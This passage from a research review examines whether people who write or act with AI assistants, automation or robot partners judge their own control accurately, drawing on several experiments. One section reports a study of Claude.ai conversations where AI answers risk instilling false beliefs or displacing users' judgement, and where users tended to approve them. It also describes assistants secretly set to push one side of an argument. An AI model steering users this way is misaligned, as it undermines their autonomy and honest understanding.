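The timing of the questions can affect the answers. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people produce ideas and texts with and without a chatbot, and asked them a week later which had involved the chatbot. People were less accurate after using AI, so a late question could not separate poor memory from poor awareness. Frequent questions during the session can also affect how people work. Park and colleagues asked for ratings after every exchange with the chatbot, and 19.2% of participants said that this had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices.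 The scores are hidden until the end because seeing them could change people's judgements. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), a tool estimated each side's contribution from the log and showed it to users. People changed their judgements after seeing the estimates, perhaps partly because they anchored on the numbers.

A second group could watch recordings of the sessions and answer the same questions about the writers. If they were as accurate as the writers, the writers' answers might rest on general ideas about what assistants do, as the inspectors' reports may have. If the writers were more accurate, they would have to know something about their own decisions that the recordings don't show, for example that they were already thinking about the shopkeepers before the proposal appeared.

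## People who feel in control while an AI sets the direction

Bhat and colleagues studied both felt control and influence in AI-assisted writing, but in different people. To study felt control, they recruited 19 people in the United States and Britain to write a post about whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3 offered to continue the text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers randomly assigned each writer an assistant that either favoured or criticised social media. Immediately after writing, each person watched a replay of the session with an interviewer for 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers disclosed the assistant's leaning only after the interview.

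### What the writers reported

Writers mostly explained their sense of control by pointing to what they could have done. One said they would not have accepted anything they disagreed with. Another saw that their post had moved away from their initial neutral position, but was comfortable with this because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". A third, asked whether the AI had influenced the writing, said no, because they had turned down some of its suggestions.

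The third writer's reasoning doesn't work. Turning down some suggestions shows that a person was selecting, but the suggestions they kept may still have changed the post. Rejected suggestions can also have an effect. Two writers disliked what the assistant proposed and wanted to argue against it, so its suggestions still gave them a subject.

Several writers described larger shifts. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. Two read the suggestions carefully at first, but as they came to trust the assistant, they began accepting suggestions before they had finished reading them, even though they could still reject them.

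Bhat and colleagues call this way of working reactive writing. A suggestion draws the writer's attention, and they keep it if they broadly agree, then adapt it with their own wording and examples. They ask themselves whether they agree with the sentence on the screen instead of what they think about social media. A writer can judge every suggestion honestly and still finish with a post they would never have planned.

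The interviews only partly support the researchers' conclusion that writers did not notice the AI's influence. Several people named an idea that came from the assistant or a change in their own position. Replaying the session may have helped them notice, since the writer who had planned to discuss benefits acknowledged the new topics afterward. Three of the 19 found the assistant mainly intrusive, and one of them typed quickly to stop suggestions from appearing.

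### Evidence from the logs

To study influence, Bhat and colleagues analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which used the same subject and a similar assistant. The writer had an assistant that favoured one side in 829 sessions and worked alone in the other 462. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it. The median writer took 28 words of a 112-word post, or 25%. In the full experiment, about one writer in ten took more than three quarters of the post from the assistant, while about one in four accepted nothing.

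Most of these people wrote most of the text in their posts themselves, but their topics shifted towards the assistant's suggestions. The researchers used a language model to sort the text into 20 topics. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who worked alone, while people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. The assistants were assigned at random, so they probably caused these differences. Some caution is needed because the researchers discarded unusable or extreme sessions, about 17% of those with an assistant and 9% of those without.

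The shift also appeared in text that people typed themselves. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of mentioning that topic in their post. If 20 in 100 people would mention cyberbullying without a suggestion, quadrupling the odds would raise that number to about 50. In self-written text alone, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise the number from 20 to about 29. Each suggestion on a topic was also associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic, about two of which people wrote themselves.

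These results for individual writers are weaker evidence of influence than the comparison between groups. The assistant continued whatever the writer had already typed, so a person who began a sentence about cyberbullying was more likely to see a suggestion about it. Some of the association may therefore reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal.

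The assistant saved people little time considering how much text it supplied. People who used it finished in about 250 seconds on average, compared with 269 for those who worked alone. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 of those 250 seconds. The researchers estimated that people spent at least 37 seconds evaluating them, which left less time to develop their own ideas.

The interviews and the logs would be easier to combine if they came from the same people. Even without matching individuals, percentages could establish a minimum overlap. For example, if 80% of writers feel in control and an assistant steers 40% of all writers, at least 20% must be steered while feeling in control. But the study provides neither percentage, because the interviewees didn't rate their control and the logs show average shifts rather than how many people the assistant steered. The two groups probably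 overlap, but the size of the overlap is unknown.

Both assistants were also unusual. They ran on GPT-3, which was already old when the study appeared in 2026. In the earlier experiment, the software kept adding a hidden instruction to argue one side, even when the writer had argued the other. A current model might make suggestions that suit each writer better, so that people accept more of them, and it might follow the writer's argument more closely. Bhat and colleagues say their findings apply most strongly to assistants with a definite opinion.

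### What the steered writers believed

Jakesch and colleagues asked people in the logged experiment about the assistant's influence, but not about their sense of control. After writing, people said whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" and whether it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument.

| Answer | People who shared the assistant's view | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
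| The suggestions were not balanced | 10% | 30% |
| The assistant affected my argument | 34% | About 20% |

People who disagreed with the assistant were more likely to notice its bias but less likely to think it had affected them.

The assistant probably swayed some people who believed it had not, as well as the minority who acknowledged an effect. Judges labelled each sentence as saying that social media is good (1), bad (−1), or both or neither (0). On average, posts written with an assistant were about 0.29 points closer to its side than posts written alone. If only the people who acknowledged an effect had moved, and they made up 34% of the writers, they would have had to move by 0.85 points on average, which is almost the distance between a balanced post and a completely one-sided one.

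This comes closer than the interviews to measuring belief and influence in the same people. But someone could recognise that the assistant had changed their argument and still feel fully in control, as one of the interviewed writers did, or deny any influence and feel that the constant suggestions had taken over the session.

People also know that suggestions can sway them. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), a study of collaborative writing with an AI agent, participants expected suggestions to affect their style and arguments even if they tried to prevent it. Some welcomed this when they were short of ideas but disliked it when they already had strong ones. However, they were predicting what such a tool would do, and people may find it harder to recognise the effect in a post they have just written.

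### Creative professionals and outside judges

Vintar and colleagues used 125 interviews with creative professionals that an AI interviewer had conducted for Anthropic. They suspected that people who described extensive AI involvement but still called themselves fully in charge were deceiving themselves, and they tested this in three ways.

First, they extracted recurring combinations of subject, verb and object, and labelled each as human agency ("I make decisions") or AI agency ("I use AI"). AI-agency phrases dominated where people explained how AI fitted into their work. Human-agency phrases became prominent again where people discussed who was in charge.

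The coding exaggerates the contrast. It counts a poet who says "I use AI" to check her spelling as describing AI agency, although she wrote the poem and decided what to check. The interviewer's questions could also have produced the change in wording. People asked how AI fits into their work will naturally say that they use it, and people asked who makes the decisions will naturally talk about deciding, so the pattern could appear even if every account were accurate.

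Second, Vintar and colleagues used software to group phrases by similarity of meaning. One version classified most phrases in every part of the interviews as human agency. The researchers suspect that the software treated "I use AI" much like "I use a pencil" because the sentences look alike. Many of the results also contradicted those of the third test.

For that test, nine creative professionals judged 120 of the interviews. The judges read what people said about their jobs, their use of AI and a recent project, but not what they said about who was in charge. They then used sliders to estimate how much AI had contributed. On average, they attributed about 32% of ideation (the path from first idea to finished work) and 24% of authorship to AI. The estimates varied widely, and in a quarter of the interviews the estimate for authorship was 40% or more.

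Vintar and colleagues say their results "weakly support" the view that creative professionals underestimate AI's contribution. Only one judge assessed each field, so an apparent difference between photographers and musicians may be a difference between their judges. The design judge reported giving AI no authorship because it cannot legally be an author. None of the judges saw the works, and most said they had struggled with the task.

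The professionals also gave no percentages of their own to compare with the judges' figures. An illustrator who says "I am fully in charge" is not claiming that AI contributed 0% of the ideas. If AI proposed a third of them and she decided which to use, she and the judge could both be right.

One case that Vintar and colleagues present as a large discrepancy shows how hard these judgements are. A freelance photo editor used AI in Photoshop to add red tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress. The judge put AI's share at 90% for both ideation and authorship, while the editor claimed to be driving the creative decisions "most of the time". But the client had asked for the tape and the heart, so those ideas came from neither the editor nor the AI. The editor also mentioned sometimes giving the AI a vaguer prompt to see what it would produce, so the editor was claiming less than total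 control, and that claim may well be accurate.

### Controls that do nothing

The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study really could reject the text the assistant proposed. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* tested what happens when some of the controls have no effect. Each of its 18 participants, half of them professional creative writers, used one of three versions of a co-writing system for 15 minutes. All three versions ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and could add up to about 100 words at a time. Six people had a version with menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity, none of which changed the text.

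Five of the six still regarded the settings as important points of control. One said, "I do feel better in general because I have more control over my work." The sixth turned down both sliders about halfway through and noticed little change.

Those who believed in the settings resemble the child with the unplugged controller, but only in regard to the settings. They could still influence the story through what they had already written, when they asked for more text, and how they edited it. Nobody rated their sense of control on a scale, and no group had working sliders for comparison, so the study cannot show how much the false controls added to people's sense of control. Some remarks may also have been about settings in general, since a person can say that adjusting a slider makes people feel more confident without having noticed any effect from this one.

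People who have a working control don't necessarily use it well, either. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter. Half watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. When a writer asked for suggestions, the assistant offered up to five, and the researchers had put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five.

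All the participants noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes. But those who had watched the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. Both groups reported a strong sense of control and ownership, with no significant difference between them. In interviews, participants explained that they could ask for suggestions when they wanted, reject them and edit the text. Their sense of control therefore seems to have depended more on having these options than on how carefully they used them.

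The difference in accepted mistakes needs confirmation because it came from an exploratory analysis and was reversed in a pilot with eight people. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions accepted after the shorter video contained errors, compared with 11% after the longer one. A missed spelling mistake is also weak evidence of who set the direction, since someone can plan every paragraph of a letter and still overlook a typo.

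### Approval of potentially disempowering conversations

In everyday use of AI, people rarely report how much control they feel, but they sometimes rate a conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used such ratings to study "disempowerment potential", the risk that an AI will give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over actions that depend on their values. They used a language model to search for this risk in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025.

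Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind. In some of these, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and appeared to send the AI's messages word for word.

Users rated a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. One would expect this if people did not notice that the AI was taking over.

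Approval is only indirect evidence that users felt in control. A user might give a thumbs-up because a message was well written or comforting. Some users wrote things like "tell me what to do" or "you know better than me". If they liked the answer, it may have been because they were glad to hand over the decision. In that case, they would have known that the AI was setting the direction, rather than wrongly believing that they were.

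Sharma and colleagues also note that each rating applied to a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same person would have rated a less directive answer. The labels are uncertain too, because the test of their accuracy was lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, but a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

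Approval was well below average in conversations where people showed signs of having actually acted or judged against their own values. This is partly by definition, since the researchers counted regret as one of those signs. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI later wrote that "it wasn't me". But approval was above average in conversations where people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. That fits with people not recognising the AI's effect on their beliefs, though they could believe something false whether or not they felt in charge of the conversation.

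### Right about the veto, wrong about the ideas

People who feel in control while an AI sets the direction may be right about that. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they could reject or change any sentence, and they could. On this reading, any mistake they made was about where their ideas came from.

Some evidence suggests that people distinguish feeling in control from authorship. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, participants tended to rate their authorship below their control. Seven of Rismani and colleagues' participants estimated their own contribution to the letter at roughly 75% to 85%, even though participants generally felt in control. One explained that the experiences were their own but that the assistant had helped to formulate most of the words.

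Some of the interviewed writers were right about how the AI had affected their ideas. One said they had agreed with points that had not occurred to them while writing. The writer whose post had moved away from neutrality knew about the shift. By contrast, the writer who had rejected some suggestions wrongly took this to mean that the AI had not influenced them.

This reading does not explain everything, because people can veto only the suggestions they see. Someone who is free to reject every suggestion can still be wrong about the range the AI could have offered. Bhat and colleagues point out that their writers could not choose which of the AI's ideas they saw. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, most people thought the suggestions were balanced, although the researchers had set the assistant to argue one side. These people were mistaken about the range of options as well as the source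 of their ideas. Whether someone in that position still leads the work is a separate question.

Researchers could find out what writers mean by control by asking them to rate it twice, before and after telling them which way the assistant leaned. A writer who meant only that she could reject suggestions would have no reason to change her rating. If she lowered it, she had probably assumed that she was also choosing the direction, although annoyance at being misled could also lower it.

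## People who cause an outcome and feel little control

People can also produce a result themselves and credit someone else with it. The best-documented example is facilitated communication, a technique that the teacher Rosemary Crossley devised for people whose autism, cerebral palsy or other condition made it hard to communicate. A helper, called the facilitator, was supposed to steady the person's hand at a keyboard without influencing the message. People who had never spoken seemed to type meaningful sentences and even long reports.

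Researchers then tested who was writing. *Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) describes a study that played separate questions to the facilitator and the client through headphones. The typed answers matched the facilitator's questions. In other studies, clients saw an object while the facilitator was out of the room, and could not describe it afterwards with the facilitator's help. According to Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, successive reviews found no empirical support for the claim that the texts came from the clients. The facilitators controlled the words but had no sense of having written them. Hundreds of facilitators had the strong impression that the clients were writing, and Wegner and colleagues think it unlikely that so many people were lying.

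### Crediting a partner who heard no questions

Wegner and colleagues first examined how people could give intelligent answers without meaning to. They asked 64 students to answer 28 yes-or-no questions at random. Answering at random should give about 50% correct answers, but the students got 82% of the easy questions (such as "Does a triangle have 3 sides?") and 54% of the hard ones right. They were largely aware of how often they were right. On average they estimated that 70% of all their answers were correct, when the true figure was 74%, and students who had answered more questions correctly gave higher estimates.

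In a second experiment, the researchers offered some students the chance to win $50 for giving the most random answers. The offer did not make their answers more random, but it lowered their estimates of how many were correct. Students who could win the prize estimated 52% and scored 64%, while the others estimated 57% and scored 60%.

In the next experiment, nineteen students each placed two fingers on the "yes" and "no" keys, and a partner rested two fingers on top of theirs. The experimenter asked the students to sense tiny movements in the partner's fingers and press the key the partner wanted to press. The partner was secretly working with the researchers and heard no questions. The students answered 87% of the easy questions correctly, but on average they credited the partner with 36% of the influence on the answers. None gave the partner 0%, and six gave more than half.

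Students' beliefs about the technique changed how much credit they gave the partner. In a fourth experiment, 66 students watched a video that either promoted facilitated communication or debunked it. Those who saw the favourable video credited the partner with 41% of the influence, compared with 24% for the others, although the two groups answered equally well. They were also more likely to say they had felt a pulse in the partner's finger just before they responded. In the last experiment, with 70 students, the partner's share was 43% when the two touched and 32% when they only sat near each other, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

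Wegner and colleagues treat 0% as the right answer, which probably makes the mistake look larger than it was. Zero is the end of the scale, so any error raises the average. Half of the fifty questions were also about the partner's life, such as whether she was a vegetarian. A student who guessed the answer from her clothes or manner had some reason to say that she had influenced it. The effect of the videos is better evidence, because the videos changed how much credit students gave to a partner who behaved the same way in both groups.

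The students also kept most of the credit, whereas facilitators attributed whole messages to their clients. Wegner and colleagues suggest that feedback may partly explain the difference. Facilitators saw sensible words appear on the screen, which may have strengthened their belief that the client was communicating, but the students received no feedback on their answers.

### Levels of automation

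A person who reports less control when a machine takes over part of a task may be right, whereas a facilitator who denies writing a message is mistaken.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling aircraft, supervise a simulated one. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the system detected it and the simulated aircraft had to change course. The researchers varied how much of the course change the participant handled and how much the system did.

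| Level of automation | Who chose the new heading | Who entered it | Who activated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | System | Person | Person |
| Third | System | System | Person |
| Highest | System | System | System |

Participants then saw a message saying whether the manoeuvre had worked, and estimated the delay between the activation and the message. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. At each higher level of automation, they gave lower ratings and judged the delay to be longer, which means that temporal binding was weaker.

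Berberian and colleagues point out that the ratings match what people actually did. At the highest level, people only watched, so a low rating was correct. The third level is harder to judge. The aircraft did not change course until the person pressed the button, so she started the manoeuvre just as she did at the lowest level, but she had not chosen it. Her lower rating is accurate if she thought the question was about working out what to do, but too low if she thought it was about causing the manoeuvre.

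People pressed the same button at the first three levels of automation, but the delay after the press seemed longer when they had done less beforehand, which indicates weaker binding. When the true delay was 0.75 seconds, the shortest in the experiment, the level of automation made no significant difference. Berberian and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation between each person's ratings and time estimates, averaging −0.84, and they regard this as support for binding as a measure of agency. That support is limited because each correlation rests on four points, one per level, and any two measures that respond to automation would be correlated across those levels.

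Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, studied a smaller kind of help, software that pulled the mouse pointer towards the nearest target. With this help, 24 participants moved the pointer to whichever of two on-screen targets they had chosen. A beep sounded 150, 400 or 700 ms after they hit the target, and they estimated the delay.

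| Help from the computer | Average error in estimating the delay |
|---|---|
| None | 17 ms too short |
| Mild | 16 ms too short |
| Medium | 10 ms too long |
| High | 5 ms too long |

When the researchers compared each level with the next, only the step from mild to medium help made a significant difference. Coyle and colleagues suggest that a computer may be able to help people up to a tipping point without weakening their sense of agency. The evidence for this tipping point is thin. Binding was no weaker with high help than with medium help, and the 26 ms difference between mild and medium is small compared with the variation between people, whose errors had standard deviations of 71 to 86 ms.

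At every level of help, people chose the target and when to move. They lost control only over the movement itself. With high help, the pointer carried on to the target even if they stopped moving the mouse. They did not rate their control, so weaker binding is the only evidence that they felt less of it. Their comments suggest they noticed even mild help, although it did not change binding.

Help can also make people feel more in control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of research on automation and agency, describes a game by Wen and colleagues in which players moved a dot that responded after a delay. Players had a stronger sense of agency when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out all of them. The dot did more of what they wanted, even though they had less control over its individual movements.

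### Giving a computer instructions

In the flight simulator and the mouse task, people shared one action with a machine, whereas someone who gives an instruction leaves the action to another party. In an earlier experiment by Pfister and colleagues, one person pressed a button and a second person responded by pressing another button, which produced an effect. The first person showed binding for the second person's press, but neither showed it for the final effect.

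*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* reports two online studies that replaced the second person with a computer. In the first, 36 people pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. People showed binding between the key press and the beep, but not between the beep and the voice or between the voice and the movement. The results were similar whether they chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar and left the choice to the computer.

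Participants in the first study had no stake in which way the square moved, so the researchers made direction matter in the second. Fifty people played a game in which a ghost moved left or right to gain or lose ten points. The researchers also removed the beep, so the voice responded directly to the key press. Binding appeared between the key press and the voice, but again not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction still made no significant difference to binding.

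Participants rated from 0 to 4 how far they had caused the ghost's last movement. They mostly judged that they had caused it after using an arrow key and that they had not after pressing the space bar. The arrow keys controlled both the timing and the direction of the movement, so the high ratings were accurate even though binding was absent.

The space bar ratings are more ambiguous. People did cause the ghost to move, since it would not have moved without the key press, so a rating near zero understates their part. But the computer picked the direction, which decided whether they won or lost points. If they thought the question was about the direction, they were right to give a low rating. Similarly, a person who asks an image generator for "anything you like" could say the picture wasn't their doing, although it would not exist without their request.

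The researchers conclude that people had no unreflective feeling of agency over the final outcome. They recommend that designers encourage users to stop and think about their responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions. The ratings support the idea that people can recognise their part when asked, but there are two reasons to doubt that the unreflective feeling was absent.

One is statistical. The size of people's errors depends on the interval's length, so the researchers subtracted the error expected at each length and analysed only the remainder, called the residual. Residuals average about zero across all the data. Suppose people underestimate one interval by 100 ms and another of the same length by 30 ms. The average underestimate is 65 ms, so the residuals are −35 ms and +35 ms. The second residual is positive, so it looks as if people overestimated that interval even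 though they underestimated it.

In the second study, the average residuals were nearly equal and opposite, at −42 ms for the first interval and +31 ms for the second. The tests therefore mainly compare the two intervals with each other. They show that binding was stronger between the key press and the voice than between the voice and the movement, but they cannot establish that there was no binding in the second interval. The researchers report a similar pattern in the raw errors only for the first study.

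The other reason is that the last interval ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, and the person did nothing at either end. Nobody estimated the interval from the key press to the ghost's movement, which would have been a more direct test of whether people connected their own action with the final outcome.

### A partner who could have acted

People can feel less in control when they have a partner, even if the partner does nothing and they produce the outcome themselves. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, asked people to stop a growing circle by pressing a key. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red they lost the maximum. They did this alone or with "Bobby", a virtual partner that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a program set to act in 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed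 80% of its maximum size.

A tone sounded when someone stopped the circle, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Participants reproduced this interval by holding down a key, then rated from 1 to 100 how much control they felt over the outcome. In conditions where people could act, the researchers analysed only the trials in which the participant stopped the circle. The analysis included 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second. The second experiment also had a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

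| | Control rating | Reproduced interval divided by true interval |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Circle stopped by itself | 32 | 1.10 |
| Alone | 69 | 0.98 |
| Bobby could act | 63 | 0.91 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Alone | 72 | 0.89 |
| Bobby could only watch | 70 | 0.87 |
| Bobby could act | 62 | 0.84 |

A lower number in the last column means stronger binding. When Bobby could act, people rated their control lower than when they were alone, but binding was stronger. In the flight simulator, by contrast, both measures fell.

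The evidence is firmer for the ratings than for binding. In the second experiment, people rated their control lower when Bobby could act than when they were alone or when he only watched, and his watching made no reliable difference to the ratings. Binding when he only watched did not differ reliably from binding in either of the other two conditions, so it is unclear whether his ability to act caused the stronger binding. In the first experiment, the binding data were only about 2.3 times as likely if Bobby made a difference as if he didn't, which Le and colleagues call anecdotal evidence.

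The drop of 5 to 10 points in the ratings could be reasonable, even though participants had stopped the circle themselves and a message on the screen confirmed it. When people were alone, a circle that they failed to stop always turned red. When Bobby could act, he would sometimes have stopped it for them, so their key presses made less difference on average. But the ratings are hard to take literally, since people gave themselves an average of 32 for a circle that they could only watch.

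Experiments with robots can test this explanation. Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced sense of agency in human-robot interaction*, used a similar task and found that people who had stopped a balloon from inflating felt less in control if a robot had been playing too, regardless of how many points they lost.

Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, then compared a robot with an air pump. In the first experiment, 30 people tried to stop a balloon before it reached a pin and burst, either alone or with a small robot called Cozmo. In 60% of the shared trials, Cozmo would step in if the person had not acted by the time the balloon was nearly at the pin, and the person would then lose no points. People rated their control lower in trials where Cozmo could have acted but did not. In a separate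 experiment, an air pump had the same influence on the task, but ratings did not fall. In a third experiment, a human partner and a robot lowered ratings by a similar amount.

If people had only been allowing for what would have happened without them, the pump should have lowered their ratings too. The results suggest that ratings also depend on whether people see the other party as an agent with its own intentions. The comparison would be stronger if the same people had worked with both the robot and the pump.

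People who rate their own control lower may still feel involved in the outcome. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots*, found that the sense of joint agency, the experience that "we did this together", depended on whether people regarded the robot as an intentional agent. Someone who felt that the robot had taken over and someone who felt that they and the robot had succeeded together might both give a lower answer to "How much control did you feel?"

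## Why influence and felt control come apart

People cannot perceive their own influence directly, because it depends on what would have happened without them. Their sense of control has to come from cues, such as whether an action worked or whether they remember making an effort. These cues usually accompany influence, so people are often right about what they did. But a machine can supply the cues without giving people any influence, or remove them without changing the influence people have. Psychologists and AI researchers have described at least five ways this could happen.

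### Results that match predictions

In the comparator model, an event feels self-caused when a person's predicted and actual sensations match. She should therefore feel that she produced a result she predicted even if a machine delivered it, and she should feel less in control than she was if her own action had a late or unexpected result.

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students use two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded 100, 400 or 700 ms after each key press. In half the trials, when the dot was already heading roughly towards the square, the computer secretly ignored presses that would have turned it away. After each trial, students rated from 1 to 9 how much control they had had over the dot.

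| Delay | Presses the computer ignored | Control ratings compared with unassisted trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Higher |

At the two longer delays, students also reached the square faster with help. Only one noticed that the computer was discarding a large share of the commands.

A strict version of the comparator model predicts the opposite, because every ignored press is a failed prediction. Wen and colleagues conclude that when the delay made it hard to connect a press with a turn, students inferred from their success that they were in control. The comparator model could explain the result if students predicted only that the dot would reach the square, which it did, but the model would then be hard to distinguish from an inference based on success.

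The match between press and turn still mattered. With help at 400 ms, students did at least as well as without help at 100 ms, yet they rated their control lower. Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016), in *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, also found that a correct result was not enough. People learned which tone followed each of two finger movements. A robot hand then moved either the same finger as the participant or a different one before the tone sounded. The expected tone strengthened temporal binding only when the robot had moved the correct finger.

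Success can also change how people judge an action that is already over. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue, and succeeded if they arrived while it was white. Their experience of steering was almost identical in successful and failed trials, but they reported more control after a success.

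To test the comparator model with a writing assistant, researchers could ask people to note what they want to say next, then show them either a sentence that says it or an equally good one that says something else. If people felt equally in control of both sentences, a match between what they intended and what they saw could not explain that feeling. They might also fail to notice the difference, as many participants did in the choice blindness experiments.

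The closest evidence concerns ownership, and it is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that people felt more ownership when suggestions matched their style. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites a study in which giving people more influence over generated text increased their sense of ownership, but personalising the text did not.

### A thought that comes just before

Wegner and Wheatley proposed in 1999 that people infer their own agency from the order of events. Under their theory of apparent mental causation, people feel that they willed an action when a thought about it comes just before it, the thought fits what happens, and no other cause is obvious. They feel this whether or not the thought caused the action.

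Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004), in *Vicarious Agency*, tested the first two conditions. Each participant stood in front of a mirror with their arms hidden under a smock. A helper stood behind them and reached forward through the sleeves, so that the helper's arms appeared where the participant's would normally be. The helper followed recorded instructions such as "wave hello with your right hand", which some participants also heard. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled and willed the movements.

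| What participants heard | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.05 | 1.74 | 1.82 |
| The helper's instructions, at the same time | 3.00 | 2.46 | 2.02 |
| Different instructions | | 1.77 | |
| The helper's instructions, 3 seconds early | | | 2.55 |
| The helper's instructions, 3 seconds late | | | 1.71 |

Hearing the right instruction in time increased the feeling of control, but hearing a wrong or late one did not. But the effect was small, and every average rating was below the midpoint of the scale. Participants knew they could not move someone else's arms, and Wegner and colleagues suggest that participants answered "as if" they could. In the third experiment, the condition closest to the original produced a rating only 0.2 points higher than the rating for silence. The significant result came from combining that condition with three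 others in which people heard the instructions in time.

The experiments also did not test the theory's third condition, because the person who made the movements was standing behind the participant. Wegner and colleagues think this may explain the low ratings. The presence of another visible possible cause could also help explain why people felt less in control of stopping a circle when a virtual partner could have stopped it. The theory therefore predicts that people will overestimate their control when something outside them supplies the thought, and underestimate it when another possible cause is obvious.

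An assistant that shows a sentence before inserting it supplies the thought just before the action, as the headphones did. Researchers could compare this with an assistant that inserts the sentence at once and lets the writer remove it afterwards. If the order did not affect how strongly people felt they had written the sentence, that would be evidence against the theory.

Inference after the event is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bonicalzi and Haggard point out that electrical stimulation of certain brain areas can give patients an urge to move even when no movement follows. These patients have no outcome from which to infer an intention. In *Schizotypy and the vicarious experience of agency*, Moore, Tang and Cioffi (2020) describe a growing consensus that signals from the motor system and cues from the situation both contribute. That would fit the dot experiment, where success affected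 the ratings only when the delay had made the link between press and turn less reliable.

### Control at different levels

Someone can choose a destination while another person drives, or drive to one that someone else chose. Kumar and Srinivasan (2014), in *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach*, argue that the sense of agency depends on the highest level at which a person achieves control. On this view, control over individual movements matters little to people's sense of agency when they reach their goal, but matters more when they miss it.

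They tested this with a game in which numbered discs, called wolves, chased a disc called the sheep. A player's joystick partly or fully controlled one wolf, and the player had to work out which wolf it was. The wolf's direction was a weighted average of the joystick's direction and one calculated by a chasing program. The joystick's weight ranged from 25% to 100%. After each round, players said which wolf was theirs, how strongly they identified with it, and how much their actions had affected it. Sixteen people played with eight wolves, and 22 others played with four.

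When players missed the sheep, they identified more strongly with their wolf the more control the joystick gave them, but the amount of control made no significant difference when they caught it. The results were less consistent when players rated how much their actions affected the wolf. In the first experiment, players with more joystick control felt they had a greater effect, and this did not depend significantly on whether they caught the sheep. The predicted pattern appeared for that question only in the second experiment. Limerick and colleagues therefore go too far when they summarise the study as showing that lower-level control has no influence on the sense of agency once people have control of the goal.

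Catching the sheep is also an imperfect measure of control over the goal. A player with a quarter of the control could win mainly because the program was steering well. In the first experiment, players won about 22% of rounds, and having more joystick control did not significantly change how often they won. Like the dot experiment, the game may therefore show that people feel more in control when things go well.

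There is better evidence that people and AI systems contribute at different levels. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* used a language model to analyse 638 real conversations with chatbots. The model divided each task into goals, such as a day's itinerary for Manhattan, and requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch, then traced whether the user or the chatbot had introduced each one. Users did 75–89% of the work of shaping goals, while chatbots did 96–99% of the work to carry them out. But the chatbots contributed more as the goals became more specific, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

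A user may therefore overestimate her control of the details if she thinks about the overall plan, or underestimate her control of the plan if she thinks about who did the work. People can distinguish between these kinds of control when researchers ask about them. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, participants rated the system's controls higher for intent and process than for expression.

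Kumar and Srinivasan make the stronger claim that once people achieve their goal, control over details no longer affects how in control they feel. Researchers could test this by restricting how much writers can edit. If writers who got the piece they wanted still felt less in control because of the restriction, the theory would be wrong about writing.

### Choosing from a menu

Kong argues that generative AI can shape a decision before a person acts, by making some options more noticeable and framing the trade-offs between them. The system produces the options, and the person compares them and picks one. The person is right to feel that they chose, but may assume they also controlled the range of options, because the screen doesn't show what the system left out.

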